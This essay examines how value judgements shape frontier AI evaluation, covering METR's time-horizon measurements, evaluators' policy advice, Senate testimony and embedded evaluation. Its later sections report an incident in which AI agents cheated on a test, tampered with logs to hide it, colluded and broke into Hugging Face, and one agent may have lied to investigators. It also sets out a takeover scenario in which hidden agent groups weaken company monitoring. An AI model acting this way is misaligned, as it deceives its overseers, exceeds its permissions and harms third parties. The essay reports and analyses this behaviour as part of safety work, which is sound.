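Rudner began from the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison should demand more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner concluded that scientists have to make ethical judgements as scientists, and not only as citizens.

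This applies to an evaluator deciding whether to warn that a model is dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *M* the harm from missing a real danger and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected harm of *p* × *M*, and warning has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*. The evaluator should therefore warn when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, an evaluator should warn when the probability of danger is above 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Suppose the evidence implies a 30% chance of danger, and count a false alarm as 1 unit of harm. With the first weighting, silence has an expected harm of 2.7 units and a warning 0.7, so the evaluator should warn. With equal weighting, silence has an expected harm of 0.3 and a warning still 0.7, so the evaluator should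 not warn. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every test result and on the probability of danger, and still give opposite verdicts.

People in the AI safety camp often think that missing a catastrophe would be far more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold for issuing a warning falls to 1%. A warning from an evaluator with that threshold might be reasonable, but the public would learn very little from it about how likely the danger was.

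In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) develops this argument using the philosopher Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk", the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. She argues that scientists also take such risks earlier, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results.

Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats dioxins, a group of pollutants, for two years. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of the rats' livers three times and counted different numbers of tumours. The third time, in 1990, seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify some growths, so they decided by majority vote. A pathologist who classifies every borderline growth the same way will probably make dioxins look safer than they are if the label is "harmless", or more dangerous if it is "cancerous". Hiding which rats had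 received the chemical would normally reduce this problem, but here the pathologists could recognise the livers from the higher-dose groups by other signs of poisoning.

Evaluators also have to judge borderline cases. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, software and staff look for runs in which a model may have cheated the scoring, and several people then review those runs and decide whether to change the score. Counting doubtful runs as successes makes a model look more capable and raises the chance of a false alarm, while counting them as failures raises the chance of missing a danger.

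Douglas does not think scientists may believe whatever suits their values. Someone who dreads an AI takeover has a reason to act on weaker evidence of one, but no extra reason to think it likely. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgements they were making. For an evaluator, that would mean explaining how it weighs missed dangers against false alarms, so that others could apply different weights to the same evidence.

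### Leaving the decision to others

The main reply to Rudner is that scientists can report a probability and let someone else decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* traces this reply to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who argued in 1956 that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. People may use one general finding for many purposes, and the scientist can't adjust the standard of evidence to suit each one. In the example above, an evaluator would report a 30% chance of danger. A government could then choose a threshold of 10% or 50% and answer to voters for it.

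This arrangement is attractive for evaluators, and it would show whether people disagree about the facts or about how serious a mistake would be. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that 30% is the right figure, and so has made the same kind of judgement again. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a statement about that confidence.

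Even if they are right, in practice an evaluator cannot read a 30% chance of catastrophe off a test log. It has to choose the tasks, decide how much effort to spend on getting the best performance from a model, classify doubtful runs and judge how far success in a simulation would carry over to real life. As Douglas points out, officials who receive only the final result cannot see the risks of error that researchers accepted along the way.

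The philosopher Isaac Levi offered a different defence, that scientists follow professional conventions instead of making the choice individually. In many fields, for example, researchers reject a hypothesis when a result is statistically significant at the 5% level. But frontier AI evaluation is young and has few settled conventions like this, so evaluators have more to decide for themselves. Even such a convention would reflect a judgement about which mistakes matter, though the whole profession would share responsibility for it.

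Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise policymakers have to make value judgements, partly because of the form their results must take. METR's graph needed a short title, and a minister may need a yes or a no. Scientists can reduce the problem by hedging, which the overview *Inductive Risk* lists among the replies to Rudner's argument. An evaluator might say that a model completed an attack in nine of ten runs, with its safeguards off and nobody defending the network. This is a much weaker claim than calling the model dangerous, but someone still has to decide which conditions are important enough to mention.

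### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known measurement shows how much can depend on a threshold. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, ranging from a question that takes a person a few seconds to projects that take many hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times.

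A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model is expected to complete half the time. It was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019. AI agents usually finish much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a model works for two hours.

METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures. If a task takes a person time *t*, the predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and a sixteenth if β is 0.5.

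METR (2026) examined its statistical choices in a March note by Alexander Barry. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest time horizon at that point, about 12 hours at a 50% success rate and a little over one hour at 80%. A journalist could accurately report either number, and readers would get very different impressions of what the model could do.

Which success rate matters depends on the consequences of failure. A criminal who can attack a network repeatedly without being caught may need to succeed only occasionally, while a company may need a success rate of 98% or more before it hands over work that is hard to check. METR publishes time horizons for 50% and 80% success but does not attempt 99%, because that would require many more tasks. The choice of rate has little effect on the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every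 204.

### Fourteen tasks

*How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, complained that people were reading far too much into METR's results. In 2025 the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, and only 14 of METR's tasks fell in that range. The topics of the tasks were public, so an AI company could improve its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. The post praised METR for disclosing all this and criticized readers, especially in the AI safety community, who were revising their forecasts and research priorities after each new point on the graph.

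Barry's note partly supports this concern. When he left out the tasks METR had made public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, although most models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Barry suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

He also found that most reasonable changes to the statistical analysis would lower recent models' 50% horizons, and that a mistake METR had just corrected had inflated some of them by up to 20%. If METR had wanted the most alarming number available, it would have had little reason to publish these findings.

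Analysts disagree even about whether METR's 80% horizon is too high or too low. Barry found that other reasonable curves often raised it, sometimes doubling it. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside reanalysis, argues that METR's 80% figures are too high by roughly a factor of ten because METR does not model how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, for example, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The reanalysis also found that several growth curves fitted the past data equally well but gave quite different forecasts.

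In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, criticise another assumption, that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without it and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute tasks and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph. They do not challenge the exponential growth.

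In January, METR (2026) had published a clarification by Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, to correct some of the misreadings. Kwa wrote that many people overstated the precision of the measurements. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He also called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought" and said METR was running short of tasks longer than two hours.

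Kwa also warned against applying the results to other kinds of work. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model had to use a computer by looking at the screen. People also could not safely delegate every task shorter than a model's horizon, since some work needs a much higher success rate. He still stood by the long-run doubling trend, which he considered more important than any single model's score. This defence is sound because errors that affect all models similarly change the height of the trend line much more than its slope.

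Meanwhile, other people were using the graph in ways METR could not control. Nguyen and Fithian write that it helped spur advocacy for slowing AI development, including by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. They presume it also convinced many people that investing in AI would bring returns. An accurate measurement can therefore help campaigners and investors with opposite aims, so their use of it is weak evidence about METR's motives.

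METR bears more responsibility for how clearly it explained the graph. In its August 2025 note, it wrote that many people had thought the trend covered all tasks, when it covered only software tasks that a computer could score, and that it wished its blog post had been clearer. Kwa's later clarification and Barry's analysis both appeared in METR's *Notes*, a section separate from its main research and labelled "rough/unpolished research updates and speculation". The label helps separate opinions from institutional findings. Kwa (2026), for example, opens a July note on Anthropic's productivity by saying that others at METR disagree with him. But *Notes* is an odd place for important warnings about METR's most famous result. On the page with the graph, METR now corrects many of the common misunderstandings.

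In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the graph, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, that was the last point added. METR could have attracted a lot of attention by announcing a new record with every release.

### Choosing what to measure

However carefully METR estimates a time horizon, it first had to decide that the ability to complete long tasks was worth measuring. One reason Kwa and colleagues give is that sufficiently capable systems might develop weapons or copy themselves outside human control. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), whose contributors came from AI companies, universities and the Alignment Research Center, had already made the broader case for testing whether models have dangerous abilities and tend to use them harmfully.

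Evaluators who study loss of control instead of, say, discrimination are making a judgement about which matters more. They might argue that a loss of control could harm everyone and might be irreversible. A critic might reply that discrimination is already harming people and should be funded first. Even a well-designed test of either problem cannot settle this disagreement.

Most philosophers accept that values influence the choice of research topics, and Rudner considered this a weak argument against neutrality. But the philosopher Philip Kitcher, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, points out that researchers also decide after each result whether to continue in the same direction, and that these decisions too depend on what they consider important. For instance, METR's trial method for measuring developers' productivity has become unreliable, but METR is looking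 for new methods because it wants to know whether AI is accelerating AI research.

Over several years, choices about what to test can produce a lopsided body of evidence even if every test is fair. A legislator who reads only the work of evaluators worried about loss of control will learn a lot about autonomous agents but little about biased hiring software, and may wrongly conclude from the lack of findings about bias that it does no harm.

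## What do evaluators say about policy as organisations?

Evaluators influence policy through what they choose to test, but they also address governments and companies directly. An evaluator may simply report findings, such as how many agents took part in an attack. It may advise on how testing should work, for example by listing the access an outside investigator needs. It may ask a government to impose binding rules on companies. Or it may campaign for or against a particular bill or a pause in AI development.

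Advice on how to test AI models is harder to classify than the work of Pielke's science arbiter, who reports findings, or his issue advocate, who campaigns. An engineer who explains how to inspect a bridge is using expertise without taking sides. But that advice is useful only to people who already think bridges need inspecting, and evaluators have often had to argue that AI models need testing.

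### METR's advice to companies and agencies

METR's best-known policy idea is the responsible scaling policy, which it proposed in September 2023 while it was still ARC Evals. A company that adopts one commits to adding safeguards as its models reach set capabilities. For example, it might promise that before it builds a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, it will have security that can stop criminals from stealing the model. If tests find that ability before the security is ready, the company has to hold the model back or stop training until the security is in place. METR says in its list of updates that it described the basic components of these policies and why it found them promising for reducing catastrophic risks.

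METR's proposal was advice that companies were free to ignore, but it covered more than testing. It recommended what a company should do after a worrying result, which is a policy question. It also included a conditional pause. This is much less than campaigning for a pause, because a company would stop only if its own tests found a danger it couldn't yet handle. Someone who expects AI to stay harmless could agree to this and expect never to have to stop.

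METR later documented the policies that companies adopted. In February 2025 it published a list that included those of Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, and that December it updated a comparison of what such policies have in common. This work is descriptive, but METR has a reason to think well of the policies, because it proposed this kind of policy and helped companies develop theirs. METR's *Chris Painter* page says that Painter, METR's president, "has helped shape" these policies and leads its engagement with governments and AI companies.

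METR also answered five US government consultations between June 2023 and March 2025:

| Date | Agency | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | National Telecommunications and Information Administration | Policy on accountability for AI |
| June 2024 | NIST | Draft guide to managing the risks of generative AI |
| September 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | Draft guidance on preventing misuse of powerful models |
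| October 2024 | Bureau of Industry and Security | Proposed rule requiring reports on advanced models and computing clusters |
| March 2025 | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Priorities for the AI Action Plan |

All of these are advice. The agencies had asked for comments, and METR's were largely technical. For instance, METR told the AI Safety Institute that its guidance should cover in more detail how to draw out a model's full abilities. The reply to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, came closest to recommending binding rules, because it concerned a proposed rule that developers would have had to obey. But the government had already proposed the rule, and METR offered suggestions on red-teaming and security. The reply on the AI Action Plan had the widest scope, because METR suggested priorities for a national plan.

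METR made a more ambitious proposal in July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations.

The investigators would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were active and whether the agents deceived people or would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the models' training. This would require them to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also remove parts of that data to see how the behaviour changed. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take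 weeks or months, and suggested that narrower ones could give the public basic facts sooner.

This is advice to companies about testing, based partly on METR's own findings. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The advice also covered work METR would soon do, because OpenAI had chosen it to assess the Hugging Face incident.

Common Dreams reports that two outside experts, Arnold and Llerena, wanted the government to compel such investigations. They called for a federal body that could demand documents and testimony and work with specialists such as METR. They pointed out that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. METR's proposal, as The Decoder describes it, would still let companies refuse an investigation.

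The federal government has since taken up incident disclosure. In October, Anthropic revealed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. The White House's Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). An official began designing a reporting process, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for responding to incidents, but telling officials about an incident still falls far short of letting outsiders investigate it.

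### Apollo's policy positions

Apollo Research has treated policy as part of its job almost from the start. By its first anniversary in May 2024, it had a "small AI governance team" alongside its technical researchers and had replied to a NIST consultation on a presidential order about AI (Apollo Research, 2024). In the reply, Apollo linked the social and economic benefits of AI to limiting the risks from accidents, misuse and loss of control.

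Apollo Research's governance team explains the organisation's technical work to governments and develops recommendations for them. *Our current policy positions*, which seems to date from mid-2024, lists the officials Apollo had met over six months, from the EU's AI Office, the UK's AI Safety Institute, Singapore's media regulator, a United Nations advisory body and several American institutions.

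Three of Apollo's five positions are mainly advice on testing. Apollo argued that evaluations alone cannot assure anyone that a system is safe, so governments need several layers of defence. It wanted tests throughout a system's life, including before a company first uses it internally. It also wanted to link test results to records of later incidents, so that governments could drop evaluations, or even evaluators, that proved ineffective.

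The other two positions come closer to recommending binding rules. One was about strengthening third-party evaluation through a code of conduct, shared norms and eventually the certification of evaluators. The other was about international monitoring of AI capabilities, which Apollo thought might lead to cross-border licensing or treaties, though it did not demand any particular outcome.

Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that evaluators need "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers, because models can increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Without such access, it warned, evaluators and governments might be unable to verify safety claims about loss of control, which could undermine the aims of the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Apollo treated these aims as worth achieving, but it was advising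 on what the laws would need in order to work rather than campaigning to get them passed.

### Two witnesses at one hearing

Both organisations testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, with Painter and Hobbhahn on the same panel (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Rogue AI*, 2026). The subcommittee wanted to discuss which policies lawmakers should pursue (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*), so a witness who made recommendations was doing what the senators had asked.

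Painter began by saying that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what people have observed from AI systems (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, he testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents during a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 eventually took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents had also worked out how to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs.

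Painter added that the break-in was an offshoot of a "much more ambitious goal" that the agents had pursued. This interpretation is less certain than the number of messages, but it is still a claim about what happened. METR says the written testimony also covers patterns across the industry and how to anticipate future incidents better, so Painter offered some advice. But all the recommendations in Liu's report come from other witnesses. The testimony therefore mainly reports findings. METR published related advice under its own name six days later, urging people to treat the tools for observing agents as critical to security.

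*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, responded to the incident by saying that AI developers should face product-liability standards (Krishnan, 2026). An evaluator that only describes an incident can still help others argue for a law, but it doesn't control which law they argue for.

Hobbhahn recommended more. He argues in his account of the hearing, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), that AI systems are becoming more capable faster than researchers are learning to align them. One of his examples is a task in which Anthropic's Claude had to speed up the code for training a small model. Claude made the code three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026.

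Apollo describes Hobbhahn's proposals as four steps to take before models learn to hide deception. Liu reports that he recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, stronger monitoring during training, testing and deployment, and preserving people's ability to inspect models' reasoning. When a senator asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret, Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months," because researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in language they could not fully understand.

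Hobbhahn's testimony is best classed as recommending binding rules, because he was telling legislators what needed to happen inside private companies. Congress could, however, pursue these steps through funding or its own purchasing, without compelling them. Hobbhahn also called the recent incidents "our warning shots" and said that "we may not be so lucky" next time. Painter had described what the agents did, whereas Hobbhahn was also trying to persuade the senators to act.

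Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Apollo had appointed to its board in January, testified at the same hearing as head of the AI Futures Project. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing each other towards superintelligence, and guessed they had about a 50% chance of automating the whole AI research process by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Hobbhahn gave a similar forecast, telling the senators that companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years.

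### The case for working inside companies

Much of the evaluators' policy work in autumn 2026 was about embedded evaluation. On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI followed Anthropic in pledging to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, which called on all frontier AI companies to do this and set five minimum conditions.

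The signatories wanted evaluators to be independent of frontier companies, which should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings. They wanted each company to give several organisations with different expertise access and let them disagree in public. They asked that evaluators be free to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with only limited and temporary redactions. They said that companies should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and that evaluators' funding should be secure enough to continue after such conclusions. They also wanted evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

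The letter is mostly advice on testing, because it asks companies to act voluntarily. But the signatories also wrote that such conditions should be increasingly "standardized, codified, and enforced", and enforcement would require someone with authority over the companies. They signed as individuals, so the signature of Charles Foster, a member of METR's policy staff, does not commit METR. The Forum, however, published the letter as its own initiative.

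Apollo made its case on 29 September in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, the finished version of a model just before its public release. Apollo gave three reasons why testing it is not enough:

- Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. A misaligned model might, for example, try to tamper with its successor.
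- Many risks depend on the company's procedures and controls as much as on the model, including whether its monitoring covers every use.
- Models may notice that they are in a test.

Apollo argued in a post that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. This is a strong argument for earlier access, because even a better test of the final checkpoint would have come too late. It doesn't show that evaluators working inside the developer would have caught the incident. Apollo disclosed near the top of the post that it had been taking steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator itself.

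The next day, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that developers make specific claims about safety and evaluators try to verify or refute them, much as auditors do in other industries. Apollo addressed the proposal to developers and other evaluators and hoped they would adopt it, so it is advice on testing. Apollo also welcomed the September statements in which the companies' leaders called for pacing AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. It may have welcomed the pacing too, but its proposals were about evaluation.

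On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert their own safeguards or those of their successors. They will also study whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they happen during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them.

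The terms were weaker than those the evaluators had called for. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes Apollo's summary of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and praised the choice of evaluators, but concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

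In September, Apollo wrote that meaningful external testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. In November, it accepted what it called "scoped rules of access". Apollo acknowledged the difference by calling the project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, and it secured the right to explain publicly what it could not assess. Its willingness to work under conditions that fell short of its own standard gives companies less reason to treat that standard as a minimum, although starting with limited access may be the best way to get more.

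### Bills and a pause

None of these acts was a campaign for a bill. For comparison, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns about superintelligence, published *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, which includes a section headed "Reasons I'm Excited About The Bill". The bill would make developers disclose details of their most advanced systems to a federal evaluation programme before deployment.

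Evaluators have had several chances to take sides in this way. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar. There have also been proposals to pause AI development and for federal pre-emption, under which a national law would override state AI laws.

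METR's list of updates has 35 entries from June 2023 to November 2026, and Apollo Research's blog page has 13 from May 2023 to October 2026. Neither organisation supports or opposes any of these bills in a title. This is only weak evidence that they stayed silent, because a letter to a governor might never appear on such a list, a post with a neutral title could contain a position, and Apollo keeps its policy writing in a separate section of its website. The titles do indicate that neither organisation made support for a bill a prominent part of its public work.

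Some evaluators' staff have had contact with politicians who favour a pause, without their organisation endorsing one. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, according to Semafor. He also invited Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, to address a private briefing for senators of both parties alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark (The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Briefing senators does not imply support for Sanders's bill. In Liu's account of the September hearing, the senators argued among themselves about a pause, and several worried that China would not stop.

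A written rule against endorsing bills would be better evidence of restraint than a list of titles. According to *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the Frontier Model Forum has a stated policy against lobbying. Meserole, its executive director, was testifying to a House subcommittee, so such a rule still leaves room to inform legislators. METR and Apollo's closest equivalents are their communication norms, which do not rule out endorsing a bill. US tax law limits how much charities may lobby, which gives METR a reason for caution that Apollo, now a company, no longer has.

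A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* replied that, as far as they knew, evaluators' work had often been "quite instrumental" in getting regulations passed. If so, an evaluator that says nothing about a bill may still influence whether it passes.

### Are evaluators creating demand for their own services?

People who call for more evaluation often work for organisations that do it. The market for evaluation could grow quickly if governments make it compulsory. In July 2026, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*). By September, the White House, AI companies and other businesses were looking for evaluators they could trust (Curi 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI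 cops*).

This objection applies most strongly to Apollo. Hobbhahn recommended stronger monitoring to the Senate, and his company sells monitoring. Certification could also help established evaluators by keeping out new competitors, particularly if the established ones help write the requirements. METR takes no money from AI companies, so it would not gain in the same way, but compulsory evaluation could still bring it more access and influence.

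Recommendations that go against the evaluators' interests are one test of the objection. Apollo told governments that evaluations were insufficient on their own, and wanted ways to "evaluate the evaluators". The Forum's condition on commercial ties could exclude an evaluator that sold software to the company it was assessing. The signatories also asked companies to give other independent researchers broader access, and not to treat embedded evaluators as a replacement for them.

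Cotra went further in September 2026 in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity. She argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature because no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Someone who only wanted to sell audits would be unlikely to tell customers that the methods weren't ready. These examples are evidence against a purely commercial motive, but they don't exclude a milder bias, since a research organisation can also benefit from the conclusion that the field needs more research.

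Many people with nothing to sell make the same recommendations. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan signed the Forum's letter, and Arnold and Llerena wanted a public body with powers that no private evaluator could have. Their support makes it less likely that the case for outside testing is merely an invention of the people who would be paid for it.

Evaluators can reply that they know better than anyone what access testing needs. A legislator would be unlikely to guess that investigators have to run the model involved in an incident, or that testing the final checkpoint is too late to catch some dangers. Evaluators learned this from their work. METR's visiting team at OpenAI, for example, could not query the model it was investigating. If legislators ignored everyone with a stake in evaluation, they would lose most of the people who understand it and have only the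 companies' account of how much access is practical.

The objection is a reason to ask evaluators about their interests and check their recommendations, but it doesn't show that any of those recommendations is wrong. The reply shows that evaluators are competent to say how to test a model, but not that they should decide whether testing is compulsory, who holds a licence or how much companies pay. Surgeons know best what an operating theatre needs, but that doesn't entitle them to set the health budget. A legislature could take its access requirements largely from METR and Apollo and have a public body that sells no evaluations decide who qualifies to carry them out.

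## How do evaluators' staff write under their own names?

METR and Apollo Research have mostly limited their official recommendations to testing. Their staff sometimes go further when they write on their own behalf. In August 2026, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research published a careful report on an attack by OpenAI's AI agents. Two days later, one of the three posted a far more alarming interpretation on her own website.

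### The Hugging Face report

OpenAI invited outsiders to study how its agents came to cheat together on a hacking test and break into Hugging Face in July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, joined them under a contract with METR. They expected to spend two days at OpenAI, but they had questions about how the company had put together its data and noted that the records were incomplete, so OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. METR took no payment, although the team used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

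The investigators wrote modestly, calling their work "brief" in the title and their answers to seven questions preliminary. They wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the test's scoring worked, and that they did not know why so many agents had stopped at about the same time. One of the report's three parts covers how they worked and what they might have missed. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI models that were often unreliable. One of these, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the attack. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes them admitting they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

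OpenAI also chose the dates the team could examine and excluded a later break-in to its own infrastructure. It could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general account of the scope and terms. The team's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had noted it.

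In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR depends on good working relationships with companies. They also worried that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. These concerns influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, and the team changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell how much of the cautious wording comes from scientific care and how much from concern for these relationships.

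Some readers blamed OpenAI for the limits. In *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) asks why the investigators had only six days and no access to the internal model that was largely responsible for starting the attack. He cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation like this. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, also wanted them to have the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have, and aimed the criticism "entirely at OpenAI".

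### "More than 50% of the way"

Cotra published *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* on her Substack, and the Effective Altruism Forum later republished it with her permission. She says near the top that the opinions are hers and "don't represent my employer or fellow investigators". She also says she was one of the investigators and links to the report.

Most of the post covers five things she was wrong about when the investigation began. For example, she had expected a few agents to have escaped separately, and had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group. These points come from the investigation, while the last part of the post gives her opinion of what they mean. She writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

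Cotra's claim is about distance, though it is easy to mistake for a probability. She places the incident above 0.5 on a scale from the earlier cheating, at 0, to a takeover, at 1. In the earlier cheating, a single agent might edit a test so that it passed. A second jump of the same size would reach 1. She measures the jump by the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-term their goals were, and how much they deceived people. These things have no common unit, so her figure is an impression, as her "feels like" acknowledges. Another investigator could study the same records and choose 10% or 80% without making an identifiable mistake.

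She then describes how a takeover might happen. After another such jump, agents might try hard to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company, and she expects them to be capable of this within about six months. The group could recruit newer models, weaken the company's security and monitoring, and gain control as the company handed over more of its work. If governments and armies had also come to depend on AI by then, the agents might be able to seize power by force. Cotra calls the progression from a hidden group to a takeover plausible.

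She added much of this explanation on 30 August in response to questions, when the shorter version was already circulating. Another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Alone again facing the possibility of AI takeover*, preserves the earlier wording, in which the 50% figure came immediately before her expectation of rapid advances over the next six months. One reader asked her how a takeover would happen, listed possibilities such as biological weapons and a robot coup, and noted that most would not be available in six months. The expanded version helped another reader, who concluded that she expected agents to be capable of the first step in six months but did not expect a takeover by then.

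A commenter on the forum suggested a less dramatic interpretation, that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their task and used secrecy and cooperation to do so. The report partly supports this, because the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually ones that OpenAI had unintentionally given impossible tasks. Cotra could answer that agents willing to do so much to pass a test would be dangerous whatever their ultimate aim. The two views differ on what the behaviour implies for future systems, which a record of one week in July cannot settle.

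METR's Frontier Risk Report was less alarming about rogue deployments than Cotra's post. According to a Meetup listing for a METR talk, the report concluded that agents could start such deployments but not hide them indefinitely. The two are compatible, since METR described the agents of early 2026 and Cotra was forecasting those of early 2027. But METR based its conclusion on an assessment of four companies, while Cotra was extrapolating from one incident.

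### From personal opinion to the news

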